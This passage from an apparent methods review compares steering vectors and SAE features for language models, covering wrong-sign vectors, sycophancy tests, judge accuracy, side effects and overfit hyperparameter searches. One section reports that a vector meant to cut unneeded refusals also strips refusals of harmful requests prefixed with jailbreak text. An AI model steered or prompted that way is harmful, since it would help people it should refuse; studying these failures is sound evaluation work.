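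Closer agreement between pairs doesn't necessarily improve steering either. When Braun put an instruction for or against the behaviour before each question, and took the activation before the answer, the pairs agreed much more closely. In most datasets, the vector from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. But these vectors steered no better than the others, probably because every pair contained the same two instructions, and their wording added the same difference to each pair. High agreement shows that the pairs share a contrast, which may not be the intended one.

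In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the shorter paper on this work, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) caution that they tested one model, one steering method and only multiple-choice questions. Their predictors also apply more naturally to difference-in-means than to SAE features, which don't come from contrast pairs. Dropping behaviours with low agreement before a comparison would favour the difference-in-means baseline by removing the cases where it does badly, just as dropping tags that no feature matched favoured SAEs in the Stack Exchange experiment.

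### When a vector seems to have the wrong sign

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that the difference-in-means vector has the wrong sign in most layers on three of four tasks. They computed each vector from 20 pairs, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found inverted vectors for sycophancy in all three models, for refusal in Qwen and Llama, and for toxicity in Llama, but none for sentiment.

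The paper's measure is the probability of a target token minus the probability of an opposing token at the start of the answer, and an input counts as wrong-way if this difference is negative. As the paper defines it, the measure doesn't subtract the difference without steering. Suppose the unsteered model gives the target token 5% and the opposing token 20%, and steering changes these to 10% and 15%. Steering has moved the model in the intended direction, but the input still counts as wrong-way because 10% is less than 15%.

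This may explain why random directions had wrong-way effects on 60 to 86% of inputs in most conditions, rather than the expected half or so. The target tokens are also ambiguous. For refusal, the target is "I", which can begin "I can't help with that" or "I'd be happy to help". The inverted effects are small where the paper gives numbers, with average scores of −0.028, −0.010 and −0.006.

The refusal vector at layer 10 of Qwen is supposed to make the model refuse more, but whether it appears to raise or lower refusal depends heavily on the test. The table gives refusal rates.

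| Test | Unsteered | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, α = 5, mainly keyword matching | 78% | 44% | 68% |
| Harmful requests, α = 3, LLM judge | 94% | – | 24% |
| Harmless requests, α = 1, LLM judge | 4% | 16% | – |

Adding the vector at α = 1 makes the model refuse more, and subtracting it at α = 3 makes the model refuse far less, so in these tests the vector has the right sign. At α = 5, adding and subtracting it both lower the refusal rate, which suggests that a push this strong disrupts refusal in either direction. A test that only added the vector at α = 5 would therefore make it seem inverted.

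If the only problem with a vector is that it points the wrong way, reversing it should help. But in free-text tests of sycophancy, the reversed vector did worse than the original in 6 of 10 conditions.

Azizi and colleagues attribute the failures to curvature. If g is the gradient of the loss (how unlikely the model finds the target token) and u is a small change in the steering vector, the loss changes by about

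g·u + ½uᵀHu

where the matrix H describes the curvature. They call the directions with the largest curvature sharp, and argue that the model's response along them varies erratically from input to input. Their remedy is to subtract the part of v that lies in the 15 sharpest directions. If this part has a share ε of the squared length of v, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is √(1 − ε). They found shares of about 1 to 5%, and at 5% the cosine is still 0.975.

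This small correction improved free-text results in all 25 conditions. For the Qwen vector in the table, it raised the refusal rate at α = 5 from 44% to 98%. The gains on sycophancy were smaller. With 200 prompts, they ranged from 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Azizi and colleagues have weaker evidence for their claim that sharp directions reverse the behaviour in all 36 token-level conditions. The wrong-way rates range from 53 to 100%, and 19 of the 36 are no higher than the 86% that random directions reached. The improvement in free text doesn't depend on this claim, and it suggests that plain difference-in-means is a weak baseline, because a slight change to the vector can make it much better. Azizi and colleagues expect the same correction to work for SAE features but report no test on them, so a fair comparison would apply it to both the difference-in-means vector and the SAE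 features.

### Margins, accuracy and free text

A forced-choice test can measure margin or accuracy. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one, and accuracy is the share of questions with a positive margin. If three questions have margins of 5, 2 and −3, raising each by 0.4 improves the average margin but leaves accuracy at two thirds.

Luo and colleagues repeated their sycophancy test on a new collection of factual claims, using 512 items to compute the direction and 1,024 to test it. In Qwen3-14B, steering raised the average margin by 0.37, and reversing the direction lowered it by 0.90, but accuracy did not improve significantly. A sign test gives the reported p-values, 0.6875 and 0.8125, when only four and five answers change, so steering probably left almost every answer as it was. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite neither measure passed, and in Gemma 3 27B the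 average margin fell by 0.13. Accuracy therefore did not transfer to the new data in any of the three models, each tested at one layer.

The margin is the more sensitive measure, so a small but real effect on the model may show up only there. That makes it better for testing whether a direction has any causal effect. But saying that such a result makes the model more truthful would be misleading.

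The choice between multiple-choice questions and free text affects SAE features and difference-in-means differently, while the choice between margin and accuracy affects them alike. Braun and Panickssery and colleagues computed their difference-in-means vectors from activations at answer letters, so a test that compares the logits of answer letters closely resembles the contrast set. An SAE learns its features mostly from running text and has no such advantage. In free text, this advantage of difference-in-means largely disappears, although a contrast set made of instructions and responses, as in AxBench, creates a similar one.

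### Correcting users or contradicting them

A direction against sycophancy should make a model correct users more often when they are wrong. But a model that contradicts every user would do equally well on a test in which all users are wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right, and tested their existing directions, unchanged, on these prompts.

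One test scored complete response choices, and another scored correct against incorrect continuations, for both Qwen and DeepSeek. In all four combinations of test and model, steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three, it also lowered that score by more than the 0.10 tolerance when the user was right.

Let w be the change when the user is wrong and r the change when the user is right. The part of the effect that favours the correct answer, whatever the user says, is (w + r)/2, and the part that opposes the user is (w − r)/2. In DeepSeek's response-choice test, w was 0.313 and r was −0.292, so the two parts are 0.01 and 0.30. In Qwen's continuation test they are 0.02 and 0.14, so in both tests almost all of the apparent correction was opposition to the user.

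The exception was Qwen's response-choice test, where steering raised the correct answer's score by 3.06 even when the user was right. But when the user was wrong, the number of correct answers went from 51 to 50 out of 64, so the higher score again did not come with more correct answers.

A difference-in-means direction or an SAE feature can represent disagreement but be mistaken for one that represents correcting mistakes. This can happen with difference-in-means when the right answer always contradicts the user in the contrast set. An SAE feature for disagreement could be labeled "correcting mistakes" if the texts used to label it happen to contain many corrections. Either direction can then score well on one-sided test prompts, in which the user is always wrong. This probably happens more often with difference-in-means, because researchers often build the contrast set and the test from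 the same template.

### Scores from people and from an LLM judge

Luo and colleagues also had the models answer the mirrored prompts in free text, and three people rated the answers. The results were the reverse of those from the response choices. Steering gave DeepSeek a net gain of 11 correct answers out of 64 when the user was wrong and 2 when the user was right, which passed both of the study's tests. Qwen's net gains were only 1 and 0, so the apparent success in its choice scores did not carry over to free text. The study capped answers at 64 tokens, and nearly all reached the limit.

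Luo and colleagues had planned to use Gemma 3 27B as an LLM judge for nearly 250,000 answers, including those from control directions. They first compared its labels with the human ratings using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. They required a score of at least 0.80, but the judge scored 0.562, and its F1 was zero for at least one of the main labels.

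Measuring only how often the judge agreed with the raters could have hidden this failure. The raters marked 83% of the answers factually correct, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have agreed with them 83% of the time on that question but could not have detected any effect of steering. Because the judge failed, Luo and colleagues treat the free-text comparison with control directions as descriptive only.

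Keyword matching can also be inaccurate. Azizi and colleagues measured Mistral's refusal rate mainly by matching phrases such as "I cannot", and found a rate of 12% without steering. An LLM judge put it at 52%, and the researchers' own reading of the answers supported the judge. Keyword matching missed refusals because Mistral often refuses by calling a request illegal and unethical. The steering methods ranked in the same order under both measures. The judge found a refusal rate of 68% with difference-in-means and 88% after the curvature correction.

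Random scoring errors make the comparison between an SAE feature and the difference-in-means baseline noisier, but systematic errors can bias it towards one method. For instance, a judge that gives higher scores to the style of the model that wrote the positive examples favours difference-in-means, because the vector includes part of that style. A judge that applies too literal a reading of the concept's name penalises an SAE feature with an imprecise label. Human ratings of a sample of outputs from each method would show whether the judge is equally accurate on both.

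### Side effects

Stronger steering usually adds more of the concept but makes the text less fluent, so the ranking of two methods can depend on how a test weighs concept against fluency. Suppose method A gets a concept rating of 1.0 and a fluency rating of 1.8, and B gets 1.5 and 1.2. A scores higher on the ordinary average (1.40 to 1.35), but B scores higher on the harmonic mean (1.33 to 1.29), which AxBench uses. A test can avoid this problem by steering with each method until fluency falls to the same level, then comparing the concept ratings. If one method has a higher concept rating at every level of fluency, it ranks higher whatever the weights.

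Steering can do other damage even when the text stays fluent. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether steering preserves general abilities, whether it preserves behaviour closely related to the target, and whether that related behaviour survives when the prompts change. They tested difference-in-means and four other methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

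One of their aims was to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour they wanted to preserve was refusing harmful requests. For the third check, they put jailbreak text, written to get around a model's refusals, in front of the harmful requests. The table shows the effect of difference-in-means.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe on harmful requests | Safe with jailbreak text |
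|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The vector removes unnecessary refusals, but the last column shows that it also removes necessary ones, which the other columns show as mostly intact. Goyal and Daumé suggest that this happens because jailbreak text moves the activations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also acts on disguised harmful ones. Adding refusals of harmful requests to the positive examples barely changed these losses.

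The other aim was to make models follow a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. In Qwen, difference-in-means raised accuracy on questions with such texts from 55% to 80% and hardly changed accuracy on questions without a text. But when the text was on a related topic and didn't answer the question, accuracy fell from 25% to 4%. For example, a question about who won a basketball championship in 1994 came with a text about the 1996 winner. So the vector seems to make the model take its answer from any supplied text, relevant or not.

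All five methods lost accuracy with irrelevant text and safety with jailbreak text in every model, so the problem isn't limited to averaging. Goyal and Daumé left out SAEs, citing SAEs' poor steering results in earlier work, so it is still unknown whether SAE features have fewer of these side effects. A benchmark that scores only the target behaviour would not detect this advantage if it exists.

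### Choosing the strength, layer and sign

Researchers usually try many settings and report the best one, which inflates the result if they choose and score on the same data. Goyal and Daumé searched every layer, the last five token positions and five strengths, which makes 800 combinations for a 32-layer model. If no combination had any effect and each result were a rate near 50% measured on 100 examples, each would have a standard error of 5 percentage points. With independent errors, the best combination would on average look about 16 points better than it was. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but it could still exceed many of the effects in the steering literature.

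The remedy is to use separate data for computing the direction, choosing the settings and measuring the final score. Goyal and Daumé used 256 examples to compute the direction, 100 to choose the settings and others for the final test.

Held-out data remove the inflation but don't make the search equally thorough for both methods. Researchers can compute a difference-in-means direction at any layer, while an SAE feature exists only where someone has trained an SAE, so a search over layers gives the baseline more chances to find a setting that really is better. Trying hundreds of SAE features for one concept gives the SAE more chances instead. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of tries, or at least report how many each had.

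The vector's sign is also a setting, although the labels fix it for difference-in-means and the decoder vector fixes it for an SAE feature. If researchers reverse a vector whenever its first result is negative, a vector with no effect will appear to have an average effect of 0.8 standard errors. Researchers may be tempted to do this layer by layer when they find inverted vectors like those that Azizi and colleagues report. Reversing a vector is legitimate if they choose the sign on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

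Luo and colleagues set the steering strength by the KL divergence on unrelated text, so they did not tune it on the behaviour. For their later tests on French and toxicity, they also chose the layer by how well the contrast pairs agreed with one another, without looking at steered outputs. Neither choice can therefore inflate the results, but a strength set this way may suit one direction better than another. Choosing the layer by agreement also favours difference-in-means, because agreement predicts how well the baseline steers and may be a poor predictor for an SAE feature.

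### Results that don't carry over to other models

A method that passes every test on one model can fail on another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three methods, none of them difference-in-means, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, carry over activations from prompts with worked examples. The third, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, and doesn't add a vector.

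The original DoLa study reported results only for the first Llama family. On a truthfulness test, DoLa raised the share of probability that the 7-billion-parameter model gave to true answers from 0.41 to 0.64. Da Silva and colleagues found that the calculation treated scores as log-probabilities without normalising them, which can favour or penalise long answers. Correcting this lowered the 0.64 to 0.52, so the formula accounted for about half of the gain.

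In most other models, DoLa made little difference on this measure. The share stayed at 0.49 in Llama 3 8B, though it fell from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen 2 72B. Da Silva and colleagues reported the best of many settings for each model, which should make the method look better than it is, so its failures are more convincing. They suggest that DoLa relies on factual knowledge building up gradually across layers, but in the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise sharply at the same layer. The effects of function vectors and task vectors also varied widely between models, and many models did not improve.

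Testing on few models makes the ranking of SAE features and difference-in-means less certain, though it doesn't predictably favour either. AxBench used two sizes of Gemma 2, with SAEs from one collection. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure for choosing features worked on Gemma but not on Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE's quality depends on its training as well as on the model, which adds a source of variation that difference-in-means doesn't have. If SAE features do worse in a new model, a second SAE for that model would be needed to tell whether the model or the SAE's training is responsible.
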